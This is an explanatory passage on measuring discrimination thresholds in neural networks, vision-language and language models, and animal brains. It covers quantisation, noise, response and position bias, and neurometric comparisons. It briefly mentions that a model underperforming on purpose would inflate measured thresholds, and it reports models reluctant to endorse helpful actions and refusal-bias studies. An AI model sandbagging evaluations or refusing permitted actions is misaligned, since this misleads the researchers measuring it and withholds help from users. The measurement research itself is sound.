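Von Strauss found that the distances grow with depth largely because the vectors become longer, and that dividing by their average length removes most of the growth. The rise in distance from 0.001 to 0.620 in Llama-3.1-8B is therefore weak evidence that later layers separate prompts better. He also divided each distance by the number of tokens in which the two prompts differ, and this ratio fell as prompts got longer. Two unrelated texts differ at nearly every position, so the divisor grows with length, and the ratio would probably fall even if changing one word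 had the same effect in long and short prompts.

The distance between two representations is informative only when compared with an error. Von Strauss proves that representations stay distinct as long as the error in each is smaller than half the smallest distance between any two of them. If the two closest vectors are 1 apart, errors of 0.5 can make them coincide, but smaller errors cannot. Applying this result requires deciding how large an error to assume.

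### What can supply a finite scale?

Computers round every number, which sets one limit on a network's resolution. In the 16-bit format that von Strauss used, an activation between 1 and 2 can change only in steps of 1/128. But a difference between two inputs disappears only if it rounds away in every activation, and a vector may contain thousands of activations. Among the prompts he drew from 100,000 texts, he found no collisions at this precision.

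Engineers often round much more coarsely to save memory, a practice called *quantisation*. Its effect depends on whether they round the weights or the activations. When Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of three models to 4 or 8 bits, no prompts collided and the smallest distances increased. Rounding the weights changes the network slightly, but its activations can still take many values. Von Strauss instead rounded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. He found no collisions with 8 bits (256 levels), but 1,713 colliding pairs with 4 bits (16 levels), mostly in the deeper layers. He set the spacing of the levels by the largest activation in each layer, so a few extreme values made the spacing coarse for all the others. A more careful scheme might have produced fewer collisions.

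Rounding limits the resolution of the model itself if the deployed model rounds its activations, but when a researcher rounds them only for the analysis, the result may depend on the size of the steps. This happened when *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) measured how much information a network's layers keep about its inputs. It sorted activations into bins and reported that this information declines during training. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the true amount cannot decline in a network that computes without noise. It is infinite for continuous inputs and constant for a finite set of inputs, because the network can store differences in arbitrarily fine variations of its activations. When they repeated the analysis with 4,096 inputs and smaller and smaller bins, the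 estimate approached ln 4096, or about 8.3 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), throughout training. The earlier decline did reflect a real change in the network, because the activations for inputs of the same class had moved closer together until they shared bins.

Goldfeld and colleagues obtained a finite measure of information by adding Gaussian noise to every hidden unit during both training and use. The information then roughly equals the logarithm of the number of groups of inputs that remain distinguishable. For example, a unit that receives four equally likely inputs carries ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats if all four outputs remain distinguishable despite the noise. The unit carries only 0.56 nats if training pushes three of the outputs so close together that the noise makes them indistinguishable from one another.

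They also suggest choosing the noise level that gives the best performance on new data. On images of handwritten digits, a network made 50 errors on average without noise, 51 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, 86 with 0.2, and about 2,200 with 0.5. A level near 0.1 is therefore defensible for that network, since its classifications do not depend on finer differences. In practice, they sometimes used more noise than was best for performance, because estimating the information at low noise takes too many samples.

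Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, is another source of noise. In the same experiment, it reduced the errors to 39. *Category learning in deep neural networks* cites dropout as a reason to treat networks as noisy, although engineers normally turn it off after training. A threshold based on dropout therefore describes the network under training conditions and may differ from its resolution in use.

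Variation among the inputs can also replace noise, as in the invented experiment with tilted lines. The main advantage is that the model and a trained decoder can receive the same pictures, so both thresholds reflect the same variation. Noise added only in the analysis makes the task harder for the decoder but not for the model.

Finally, a researcher can limit the decoder, for example by making it linear or training it on few examples. Such a decoder can confuse distinct representations even without noise, so the threshold depends partly on the decoder.

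### How the threshold depends on the chosen noise

Suppose a researcher adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every activation. If the activations together change by an amount |f′| per unit of stimulus, the threshold for 75% correct is

threshold = 0.95 σ / |f′|

*Closed-loop estimation of retinal network sensitivity reveals signature of efficient coding* (2016) applies the same proportionality to recordings from the retina, using noise measured from the cells.

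Researchers often choose σ themselves for a network. The following table compares two invented reference stimuli. The activations change by 5 per unit near stimulus A and by 2.5 per unit near stimulus B.

| Noise σ | Threshold near A | Threshold near B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0019 | 0.0038 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.038 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 2 |

The individual thresholds vary a hundredfold, and nothing in the network is a reason to choose one row over another. The ratio is the same in every row, which is why Berardino and colleagues compared thresholds within a layer as ratios.

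Even the ratio assumes that the noise is equally large at A and B. If it were half as large at B, the two thresholds would be the same. *Information theoretic study of the neural geometry induced by category learning* (2023) assumes noise that depends on activation strength, and such noise can change which stimuli appear easiest to discriminate. The formula also holds only close to each reference, so it may fail if σ is large.

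### A trade-off between identifying and comparing

Coarse representations can be useful. A model that treats similar things as similar can generalise from one to another, but this may make them harder to tell apart. In *Bound by Semanticity*, Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2026) derive formulas for this trade-off.

Their model receives two items and a third stimulus, the probe. In the generalisation task, it has to choose the item closer to the probe. In the identification task, the probe is identical to one of the items, and the model has to choose that item. The model computes a similarity between the probe and each item and chooses each item with a probability proportional to its similarity. In the simplest version, similarity is 1 up to a distance ε and 0 beyond it, and the model chooses at random if both items have the same similarity.

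Let b be the probability that a randomly chosen item lies within ε of the probe. In the identification task, the matching item always has a similarity of 1. The other item also has a similarity of 1 with probability b, and the model then guesses and is wrong half the time. The probability of a correct answer is therefore

p(identification) = 1 − b/2

In the generalisation task, the model is certain to be right if exactly one item lies within ε, which happens with probability 2b(1 − b). Otherwise it guesses. This gives ½ + b − b². If some regions of the stimulus space are more crowded than others, b varies from probe to probe, and averaging over probes gives

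p(generalisation) = ½ + ⟨b⟩ − ⟨b⟩² − Var(b)

where ⟨b⟩ is the average and Var(b) the variance. Without the variance term, the two formulas give these values:

| Average b | Generalisation | Identification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

As b rises to 0.5, generalisation improves but identification becomes less accurate. Above 0.5, both get worse because the probe resembles too many items. Uneven crowding lowers generalisation further. If b is 0.2 for half the probes and 0.8 for the rest, generalisation falls from 0.75 to 0.66.

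Identification becomes less accurate as the number of items grows. With n items and the same b for every probe, accuracy is (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ)/(nb). At b = 0.5, it drops from 75% with two items to 25% with eight. Nurisso and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why both people and large models do poorly at keeping track of many objects at once.

The first test of the theory used a small ReLU network with ten hidden units, which learned to judge distances among 50 points on a circle. Early in training, its identification and generalisation scores both rose. Once they reached the predicted boundary, identification continued to improve while generalisation declined. The similarity that the network learned fell gradually with distance instead of dropping suddenly to zero, and a version of the formulas that assumes a linear decline fitted the results well. A network trained only to reproduce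 its input improved at identification but not at generalisation.

They then trained the convolutional network ResNet-50 to identify bird species and to judge which of two species was the closer evolutionary relative of a third. When the evolutionary judgements were given more weight during training, the network got better at them and worse at identification, as the theory predicts.

The evidence from larger models is less direct. Nurisso and colleagues tested two vision-language models on identifying which of four black shapes, one in each corner of a picture, was closest to a red cross. Accuracy fell beyond a certain distance. They also tested three language models on identifying which of two people was born closer to a given year. Accuracy fell as that year moved away from both birth years, which they interpret as a resolution of about 70 to 80 years. They acknowledge that they have not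 yet shown the trade-off itself in these models.

Weber's law could also explain the result with birth years. If the two people were born in 1580 and 1620, the year 1570 is 10 years from one and 50 from the other, while 1300 is 280 and 320 years away. The difference is 40 years in both cases, but a model that compares intervals by their ratio would make more errors with 1300 even if its sense of similarity had no cutoff.

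Nurisso and colleagues call ε the "resolution", but it is the distance over which a model preserves information about similarity, not a JND. A value of 70 to 80 years does not mean that the models confuse 1600 with 1650. The theory assumes that every stimulus has its own representation, so all the errors arise when the model compares them. How ε relates to a threshold depends on the shape of the similarity function and on the rule for choosing. If similarity declines linearly with distance and the model chooses in proportion to similarity, it identifies the right item 67% of the time when the two items are half of ε apart, and 75% of the time when they are two-thirds of ε apart. If it always chose the more similar item, it would be right however close the two items were, because nothing is as similar to the probe as its exact match.

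## How are discrimination thresholds measured on vision and language models?

Researchers can measure a behavioural threshold even on a model whose activations they cannot inspect, because they need only stimuli and the model's answers. The basic arithmetic is the same as for the tilted lines. It is harder to decide what should vary from trial to trial and how to prevent a model's preference for one answer from affecting the result.

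### The procedure

The researcher starts with a stimulus dimension that she can change in small steps. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) tested one multimodal model (a language model that also accepts images) on three such dimensions: the contrast of two patches of visual noise, the size of two circles, and the shape of a rounded rectangle.

The experimenter then chooses which differences to show. Differences so large that every answer is correct contribute little to the estimate, so the confidence study placed most of its stimuli near the boundary between the two answers and added some easier ones. Adaptive methods instead choose each stimulus based on the answers so far. One such method, *ALINE* (2025), concentrated its stimuli near the estimated threshold when the aim was to find the threshold and slope.

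A model's answer can be recorded as a word or as the probabilities it assigns to the possible words. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used probabilities when asking language models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The score for each text was log P("AI") − log P("human"), with each probability summed over the different spellings of the word. Laubrock excluded a result from the statistical comparisons if the model put less than 30% of its probability on the two words together.

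A model's output probabilities show how strongly it prefers an answer, which a one-word answer does not. Laubrock calculated how often a randomly chosen AI text scored higher than a randomly chosen human text. This proportion can be treated as the proportion correct (PC) in a two-choice task, so PC = Φ(d′/√2) converts it to d′. This d′ measures the resolution of the output scores, which may be finer than that of the one-word answers.

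After fitting a curve and reading off the threshold, the researcher needs to estimate the threshold's uncertainty, usually with the *bootstrap*. She draws a new data set of the same size at random from the original trials, with repeats allowed, and fits the curve again. She repeats both steps thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the resulting thresholds form a 95% confidence interval. For the invented tilt data, with a threshold of 3.2°, the interval would run from about 2.8° to 3.7°.

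That interval assumes 200 independent trials at each difference. If she had shown only 20 pairs of pictures ten times each, and the model had given the same answer each time it saw a pair, the interval would run from roughly 2.3° to 5.5°. The bootstrap therefore has to redraw whole pairs instead of single answers. Laubrock redrew whole groups of texts derived from the same original, and *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) redrew combinations of an image and a question wording.

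### What makes a model's answers vary

Random sampling of the output is one source of variation. Suppose a model's score for "B" exceeds its score for "A" by 0.5 for every degree that line B leans further. The model turns the scores into probabilities and draws its answer at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much chance matters. With a score gap g and temperature T, the probability of the correct answer is

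P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

This reaches 75% when g is about 1.1T. The threshold is therefore 1.1° at a temperature of 0.5, 2.2° at 1 and 4.4° at 2. At zero temperature, the model always gives the higher-scoring answer, and the threshold disappears. A threshold due to sampling alone thus depends on a user-chosen setting, just as the thresholds in the previous section depended on the assumed noise. Reading the probabilities directly saves trials, but they are still computed at a particular temperature, usually 1.

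Temperature has further effects when answers are longer than one word. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, collected 168,000 answers to factual questions from three models at seven temperatures, and measured how well the probability of each answer separated correct answers from wrong ones. Cacioli had predicted that temperature would change only the models' bias, but the separation also improved as the temperature rose, even though the answers got worse. One model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. A model writes different answers at different temperatures, so measurements at two temperatures are not made on the same items.

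Noise in the stimulus is easier to interpret. If the researcher adds fresh random noise to each image, the threshold is how strong a signal must be for the model to detect it in that noise. She also knows the statistics of the noise, so she may be able to calculate the lowest possible threshold.

Varying the items introduces differences that the model should ignore. For example, a model might tend to judge longer lines as more tilted. Its threshold would then be higher for lines of mixed lengths than for lines of equal length, even if its representation of tilt is equally fine-grained in both cases.

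Pooling answers from different prompt wordings can produce a misleading curve. Suppose a model reports every pattern above a contrast of 0.02 under one wording, and every pattern above 0.06 under another. Between those contrasts, the pooled answers are 50% "yes", and a smooth curve fitted to them makes the model look like a noisy observer, even though its threshold is perfectly sharp under each wording. Fitting a separate curve for each wording avoids this mistake.

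### Contrast thresholds of multimodal models

Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured how much contrast a model needs before it reports a pattern. They tested eight openly available models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. The images contained random noise filtered to a particular *spatial frequency*, the fineness of a pattern in cycles per degree of visual angle. For each frequency and question wording, they showed ten images at each of 160 contrasts between 0 and 0.8 and asked for a yes-or-no answer.

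They fitted a Weibull curve to the proportion of "yes" answers:

P(c) = 1 − e^(−(c/α)^β)

Here c is the contrast, α sets the curve's position and β sets its steepness. The threshold is the contrast at which P(c) is 50%. Contrast sensitivity is the inverse of the threshold, so a threshold of 0.02 gives a sensitivity of 50. Plotting sensitivity against spatial frequency gives the *contrast sensitivity function*, which in people peaks at about 4 to 6 cycles per degree.

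Some models had a similar peak at intermediate frequencies, while others had flatter curves or curves without a peak. Most were less sensitive than people at low frequencies. Across the eight models, the correlation with the human curve ranged from 0.31 to 0.86. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the highest correlation, but no model's sensitivity values were further from the human ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B's values were closest to the human ones, but its correlation was only 0.54. Size did not reliably help, since the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL had the lowest correlation.

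The tested contrasts were about 0.005 apart, so any threshold below 0.005 (a sensitivity above 200) depends more on the shape of the fitted curve than on the data.

The thresholds also depended on the wording. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues used 25 versions of the question, with ten nouns, ten adjectives and five changes of word order. The InternVL2.5 models' answers varied most between versions, and those of LLaVA-1.5-7B were more stable. A model that always answered "yes" would be perfectly stable, so stability is not evidence of good vision. In a different task, Mehmood, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked six models to compare images for contrast and colourfulness, and they also caution that self-consistency does not guarantee perceptual validity (*Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data*).

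Some of the variation may be reasonable, because the nouns included "pattern", "noise", "design" and "motif", and a person could sensibly say that an image of filtered noise contains noise but no design. The 25 versions therefore changed the question's meaning as well as its wording. Either way, the threshold applies to a model with a particular prompt. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) also describes the uses of such models as prompt-dependent.

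Another test suggests that the curves reflect how the models process images. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues removed one band of frequencies at a time from photographs, or added noise in that band, and measured how well two InternVL3 models classified them. They kept the total change in pixel values equal across bands. Accuracy fell most in the bands where each model's contrast sensitivity was highest. A general preference for answering "yes" or "no" would not easily explain this pattern.

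### How response bias moves a yes/no threshold

In signal detection theory, an observer answers "yes" when the evidence on a trial exceeds a cutoff. The *criterion* c gives the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the average evidence with and without a signal. A positive c means that the observer is reluctant to say yes. If the noise is normal and equally large in both cases, then

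P(yes | signal) = Φ(d′/2 − c)

P(yes | no signal) = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses these formulas to model a recognition-memory task. They also apply to a faint pattern. For example, two observers who differ only in their criterion could both have a d′ of 1 for a pattern with a contrast of 0.01.

| | Unbiased (c = 0) | Reluctant (c = 1) |
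|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to the pattern | 69% | 31% |
| "Yes" to a blank image | 31% | 7% |
| d′ | 1 | 1 |
| Contrast at which half the answers are "yes" | 0.005 | 0.015 |

The last row assumes that d′ grows in proportion to contrast and that each observer's cutoff stays fixed. The cutoff is 0.5 standard deviations above the average evidence from a blank image for the unbiased observer, and 1.5 above it for the reluctant observer. An observer answers "yes" half the time when the pattern raises the average evidence to the cutoff. The reluctant observer's threshold is therefore three times as high, although the two observers are equally sensitive.

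Bias can also make an observer seem more sensitive than it is. An observer that says "yes" to half of all blank images has a 50% threshold of zero, whatever the quality of its representation. A behavioural threshold taken from "yes" answers alone is therefore not guaranteed to be an upper limit on the best readout's threshold.

Response bias affects the contrast-sensitivity results. The Weibull curve starts at zero, which assumes that a model never answers "yes" to a blank image, and the 50% point depends on each model's criterion for answering "yes". If the criterion affects all frequencies alike, the bias multiplies every threshold by the same factor. This changes the height of the contrast sensitivity function but not its correlation with the human curve, so the correlations are more trustworthy than the absolute values.

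The remedy is to also show images without a signal and estimate d′ from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. The same two rates give the criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. The contrast study included images with zero contrast, but these are all the same uniform grey, so the answers under a given wording could differ only because of random sampling.

Language models often have strong biases of this kind. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked open models questions such as whether using a humidifier is wise in a very dry room. A rule scored how much each action would help, from −3 to 3. They plotted the share of "yes" answers against this score, then measured sensitivity by the curve's slope and the criterion by its 50% point, the score at which the curve crossed 50%. Of the 21 models with a well-determined 50% point, 18 answered "yes" less often than the rule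 warranted. For nine of the 21, the observed share of "yes" answers never reached one half, so the 50% point came only from the fitted curve.

Dong and colleagues also reversed the question, asking, for instance, "Is using the tool a mistake?", to separate reluctance to act from a preference for the word "No". In four of the 16 models they tested this way, the preference for "No" accounted for most of the bias. The other 12 remained reluctant to act.

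Instructions can also shift the criterion. Laubrock told models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. The criterion shifted by 1.19 on average, while d′ changed by only 0.14. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same measures to refusals, treating an unsafe request as the signal and a refusal as the "yes" answer. It found that system prompts changed the criterion more than they changed d′.

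### Forced choice and position bias

A two-alternative forced-choice question, such as "Which line leans further?", avoids any bias against answering "yes". But a model's answers may still be biased towards the first picture, the left side or the letter A. *EditReward* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, was right in 55.28% of image comparisons when the better image was always on the left, and in 50.16% when always on the right. In Laubrock's study, the base version of OLMo 2, an open language model, labelled 89% of short chat messages AI-written with the answer options in one order and none with them in the other.

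Researchers usually balance the order so that the correct answer appears equally often in each position. The confidence study also varied which letter stood for which side, to separate a preference for a side from a preference for a letter. The study of visual illusions added mirror-reversed images, so that a model with a fixed preference for one side would choose the illusory answer exactly half the time. Researchers can also present every order and average the predictions. *Hearing the Order* (2025) notes that such methods consistently reduce position bias in multiple-choice tests but require more computation.

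Balancing removes the advantage of the preferred position, but the bias still lowers accuracy. For example, an observer with a d′ of 1 would get 76% of two-choice trials right without bias. If a preference for the first picture adds one standard deviation to the evidence in its favour, the observer is right on 96% of trials when the first picture is correct and 38% when the second is, an average of 67%. This much bias would raise the 75% threshold for the tilted lines from 3.2° to about 5.0°.

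The researcher can correct for this by counting "first" answers as hits when the first picture is correct and as false alarms when the second is. In the example, z(0.96) − z(0.62) is about 1.41, and dividing by √2 recovers the d′ of 1. She can also plot the proportion of "first" answers against the signed difference between the pictures. A constant bias then shifts the 50% point, which Liang and Acuna call the *point of subjective equivalence*, but doesn't change the steepness of the curve.

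Neither correction works if the answers hardly vary. A model that always picks the first picture scores 50% at every difference, so its threshold can't be estimated from its answers, although the probabilities it assigns to them may still vary with the stimulus. Nearly constant answers are common. In 23 of the 36 conditions that Laubrock tested with the plain prompt, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Laubrock therefore averaged the scores over both orders of the options. Changing the order moved the criterion by 0.78 on average and the sensitivity, d′, by 0.16.

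### Thresholds for correlation in scatterplots

Forced choice also allows direct comparisons with human data. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (Reda, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used forced choice to test whether simple image statistics could explain how well people judge correlation in scatterplots. In an earlier experiment by Harrison and colleagues, people saw two scatterplots side by side and picked the one with the stronger correlation.

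Reda and colleagues tested an image model that uses fixed filters rather than a neural network. It applies the filters to each picture and summarises their responses in about 1,000 numbers, following a theory of how early vision represents texture. They then trained a linear classifier to decide which of two plots had the higher correlation, using the difference between their summaries. They trained it on the true correlations and used no human judgements.

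They tested it at six reference correlations from 0.3 to 0.8. To imitate an experiment with 100 people, they generated 100 new sets of plots, each with 400 pairs per reference correlation. They fitted a Weibull curve to each set of answers and took the 75% point as the JND, then refitted the human data the same way. The model's average JNDs fell within or just outside the 95% confidence intervals of the human averages. Near a correlation of 0.4, the JND was about 0.1. The JND shrank as the reference correlation rose, for both the model and people.

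The 100 "participants" shared one classifier and differed only in the plots they received. The narrow confidence intervals around the model's averages therefore reflect variation among plots, not among observers. The model did not reproduce the differences between people.

In neural network terms, the result is a decoder threshold for a set of image statistics. These statistics contain enough information to match average human performance, but the result does not show that people use them, since other representations might support the same thresholds. The match may also depend partly on the number of training examples, because a classifier trained on more might have outperformed people.

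### Comparison with an ideal observer

Most experiments cannot show how far a threshold is above the lowest possible one. *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity* (Reith and Wandell, 2019) uses a task for which the lowest possible threshold can be calculated. The task is to decide whether an image contains a known faint pattern, using a simulated camera whose only noise comes from the random arrival of photons. No method can do better on average than an *ideal observer*, which knows the pattern and the statistics of the noise, calculates how probable the image would be with and without the pattern, and chooses whichever case makes the image more probable.

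They compared this observer with ResNet-18, a convolutional image network, and with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns one weight for each pixel. They trained the network on 300,000 images for each pattern and contrast, and set the threshold at a d′ of 1.5. The table gives contrast sensitivity as a share of the ideal observer's. The last column gives the square of the network's share, which estimates its efficiency if d′ is proportional to contrast.

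| Pattern | SVM | ResNet-18 | Efficiency of ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular stripes | 37% | 97% | 94% |
| Faces | about 33% | 94% | 89% |
| Repeating textures | 36% | 82% | 67% |
| Stripes with scrambled pixels | about 38% | 30% | 9% |

Scrambling the pixels does not affect the ideal observer, which treats each pixel separately. ResNet-18 applies the same small filters across the whole image, a design that Reith and Wandell suggest suits repeating patterns. The network also performed poorly on irregular textures, where the ideal observer was about three times as sensitive.

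The SVM's share stayed between about 33% and 38% for all four kinds of pattern. The SVM did not learn the best weights, and more training images did not help. Its linear form did not limit it, because the ideal rule for a known pattern in photon noise is also a weighted sum of the pixel values. A researcher with only the SVM's results would have considerably underestimated the information in the images.

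An observer's threshold can rise without its efficiency falling. When the pattern could appear in any of 16 places, ResNet-18 became about half as sensitive, but so did the ideal observer, because the extra uncertainty made the task harder.

Reith and Wandell trained a new network for every pattern and contrast, so each point on a curve comes from a different network. The thresholds therefore measure what ResNet-18 can learn to detect. A network already trained for some other purpose and then tested on the same patterns could do much worse.

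### Does the model understand the task?

Reith and Wandell's networks needed no instructions, because training defined the task for them. A language model has to infer the task from the prompt, so a threshold measured from its answers reflects its resolution only if it has inferred the task correctly. The Weber fractions for numbers that Cacioli measured also depend on this assumption.

Easy trials help check whether a model understands the question. If it picks the more tilted line almost every time at a difference of 30°, it probably does, and its errors at 2° are more likely to reflect limited resolution. If it fails at 30° too, the experiment has not measured a threshold. However, a model can succeed on easy trials without using the dimension in the intended way. In the study by Dong and colleagues, the share of "yes" answers jumped between scores of −1 and 0 but barely changed from +1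 to +3. The models separated actions that would make things worse from all the others, but they accepted actions that would leave things no better about as often as helpful ones, and a larger benefit did not reliably raise the share. The slope of a smooth curve fitted to such answers does not describe gradual sensitivity to the score.

The procedure also assumes that the model answers as accurately as it can, because deliberate underperformance would raise the measured threshold.

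## What happened when neuroscientists compared neural and behavioural thresholds?

A behavioural threshold, even from an observer that understands the task, only sets an upper limit on the threshold of the best readout. Neuroscientists try to estimate the best readout's threshold by recording neurons. They show an animal stimuli that differ by small amounts, decode the stimulus from the recorded activity on each trial, and plot the proportion of correct decisions against the size of the difference. This curve is called a *neurometric function*, and its threshold is a decoder threshold. When compared with the animal's own threshold, the decoder threshold has been nearly equal in monkeys and has differed by a factor of about 100 in mice.

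### Single neurons that matched a monkey

In *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992) trained three monkeys to judge the direction of moving dots. On each trial, a monkey watched a field of flickering dots for two seconds. Some moved together in one of two opposite directions, and the rest appeared at random places. The monkey then looked towards one of two lights to report the direction. The task became harder as the share of dots moving together fell.

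Meanwhile, Britten and colleagues recorded one neuron at a time from the middle temporal area (MT), where most neurons respond more strongly to one direction of motion than to its opposite. They collected neural and behavioural data on the same trials, whereas most earlier comparisons had combined data from different times and conditions, and often from different species. They also adjusted the size, speed and direction of the motion to suit each neuron.

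To turn spike counts into decisions, the neuroscientists imagined a second neuron with the opposite preference, and a decoder that picks the preferred direction of whichever neuron fires more. They used the recorded neuron's responses to the opposite direction as the second neuron's responses. The decoder's accuracy is then the probability that a count from a preferred-direction trial exceeds a count from an opposite-direction trial. For one neuron, accuracy was 99% when 12.8% of the dots moved together and 51% when 0.8% did. The neuron's threshold, defined as the percentage of dots that had to move together for 82% correct decisions, was 4.4%, compared with 6.1% for the monkey.

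Across 216 neurons, the neuronal threshold was on average 1.19 times the monkey's. For 109 of them, the neurometric and psychometric functions were statistically indistinguishable. The ratio between the two thresholds varied widely across neurons. One neuron had a threshold of 4.7% when the monkey's was 13.0%, and another had a threshold of 14.8% when the monkey's was 3.7%.

These results raise the question of why the monkey did no better than one of its neurons. If n neurons are equally sensitive and every pair has a noise correlation of ρ, averaging them multiplies d′ by

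√(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Averaging the responses of 100 independent neurons improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 10. If the noise in each pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.1, the factor is only 3.0, and it stays below 3.2 however many neurons are added. Britten and colleagues therefore concluded that the monkey's decisions rested either on a few independent neurons or on a much larger pool with partly shared noise.

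Even allowing for correlated responses, a pool of 100 such neurons could be about three times as sensitive as the monkey. The real pool was probably less sensitive, because the experimenters had tailored the stimulus to the neuron they were recording, and it would have suited many others less well. Noise may also enter at the decision stage. In *A computational analysis of the relationship between neuronal and behavioral responses*, Shadlen, Britten and colleagues (1996) simulated decisions that pool MT responses and found that substantial noise at this stage could reconcile a large pool with the monkey's performance.

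### A hundredfold gap in mice

In *High precision coding in visual cortex*, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) showed mice striped patterns at random orientations and recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex, using a microscope that detects neural activity as changes in fluorescence. Individual neurons responded unreliably, so the researchers decoded the orientation from a weighted sum of the neurons' responses, with weights fitted by linear regression.

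In the most demanding test, neuroscientists showed mice about 4,000 patterns with orientations between 43° and 47°, and a decoder used the neural activity to classify each as above or below 45°. The threshold for 75% correct was 0.35° in the primary visual cortex (V1) and 0.37° in higher visual areas. A behavioural experiment from another laboratory had found that mice could only distinguish orientations about 29° apart. Even highly trained people need a difference of about 1°.

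The decoder had to account for noise shared between neurons to do this well. When estimating any orientation on the full circle, a decoder that treated the neurons as independent had a median error of 2.3°, compared with 1.0° for the linear decoder.

Stringer and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap between neural and behavioural thresholds. They checked whether the information stays in V1 and found nearly the same threshold in higher visual areas. They also tested whether the patterns were unusually easy to decode and whether the mice were unusually alert. The following thresholds come from recordings with fewer patterns per degree, so the starting value is higher than 0.35°.

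| Condition | Decoder threshold |
|---|---|
| Original patterns | 1.06° |
| Mouse sitting still | 1.27° |
| Decoder trained on the first part of a session and tested on the rest | 1.17° |
| Drifting patterns at 5% contrast, the hardest tested | 1.86° |

None of these changes comes close to explaining a behavioural threshold of 29°. An animal might also fail to learn good weights because it has to learn from one trial at a time. But a simple learning rule that adjusted its weights after every trial got 83% of decisions right for orientations within 2° of the boundary, compared with 85% for a decoder with access to all the trials at once.

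The neuroscientists concluded that the brain's own downstream decoders limit perception in mice. Variability in V1 also did not explain the animals' variable behaviour in a discrimination task. *High precision coding* (Burrows, 2021) summarises a seminar on this analysis, in which the researchers trained decoders on stimuli from both correct and incorrect trials. Outside the primary sensory areas, the output of these trained decoders followed the animal's choice more closely than the stimulus once the animal began to respond.

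Behavioural thresholds in mice vary so much between studies that the size of the gap is less certain than its existence. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* cites thresholds from 6.6° to 30–40°, and *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* found 47° to 50° with an adaptive procedure. In *First spikes in visual cortex enable perceptual discrimination*, three mice learned to distinguish orientations 15° apart with 90% accuracy, which suggests a threshold of about 8° for 75% accuracy if d′ grows in proportion to the angle. The behavioural thresholds, from 6.6° to 50°, are 19 to 143 times the neural threshold of 0.35°. Even a gap of 19 times implies a readout efficiency of only about 0.3% (1/19²).

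This figure compares measurements from different animals under different conditions. The decoder was trained on thousands of patterns around a single boundary, whereas the recorded mice had no orientation task. Stringer and colleagues also note that mice might use fine orientation information for something other than the choices that laboratory tasks reward, in which case low efficiency in the task would not mean that the brain wastes the information.

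### Does shared noise limit the information?

The opposing view starts from noise that resembles a change in the stimulus, which caps the information in any population. Neuroscientists call its effect on pairs of neurons *information-limiting correlations*. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, compared models with and without it. If Σ is the covariance of the remaining noise, the total covariance with the limiting component is Σ + εf′f′ᵀ, and the best linear estimate of the stimulus has a variance of

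1/(f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′) + ε

The first term shrinks as neurons are added, but ε stays the same. In the *extensive-information* model, ε is zero, so the information keeps growing with the population. In the *limited-information* model, ε is greater than zero.

The two models can imply very different efficiencies for the same behaviour. For example, suppose an animal's estimate of a stimulus has a variance of 1, and an estimate from any single neuron has a variance of 100. If the animal has 10,000 neurons with independent noise, the best possible estimate has a variance of 0.01, so the animal's efficiency is 1%. Now suppose instead that all the neurons share a noise component with a variance of 0.8, out of each neuron's total of 100. The best possible variance is then about 0.81, and the animal's efficiency is 81%. The noise correlation between any two neurons is only 0.008, which an experimenter could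 easily miss.

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues looked for evidence in *choice correlations*. A neuron's choice correlation is the correlation between its activity and the animal's estimate over repeated trials with the same stimulus. If the brain reads its neurons optimally, then

choice correlation = animal's threshold / neuron's threshold

If the brain decoded 10,000 equally sensitive, independent neurons optimally, its threshold would be 100 times lower than any single neuron's. Each neuron's choice correlation would then be 0.01, too small to detect in practice. Measured choice correlations are much larger, so either the neurons share noise that limits their combined information, or the brain relies on the noisiest patterns of activity and recovers only a tiny fraction of the information available.

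They applied this test to recordings from 129 neurons in the brain area MSTd and 88 in the area VIP, made in monkeys judging which way they were moving. In MSTd, the measured choice correlations were close to the optimal prediction, with slopes of 1.11 when the monkeys felt the motion and 1.24 when they saw it. In VIP, they were about twice as large as predicted, with slopes of 2.37 and 1.98. But inactivating VIP did not impair the monkeys' judgements, whereas inactivating MSTd did.

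VIP's high choice correlations could come from noise that it shares with neurons the brain does read. Depending on the structure of the noise, the data were consistent with the brain giving VIP too much weight or too little. The combined readout was suboptimal in both cases, but its overall efficiency remained unknown because the total information was unknown.

### How information grows with the number of neurons

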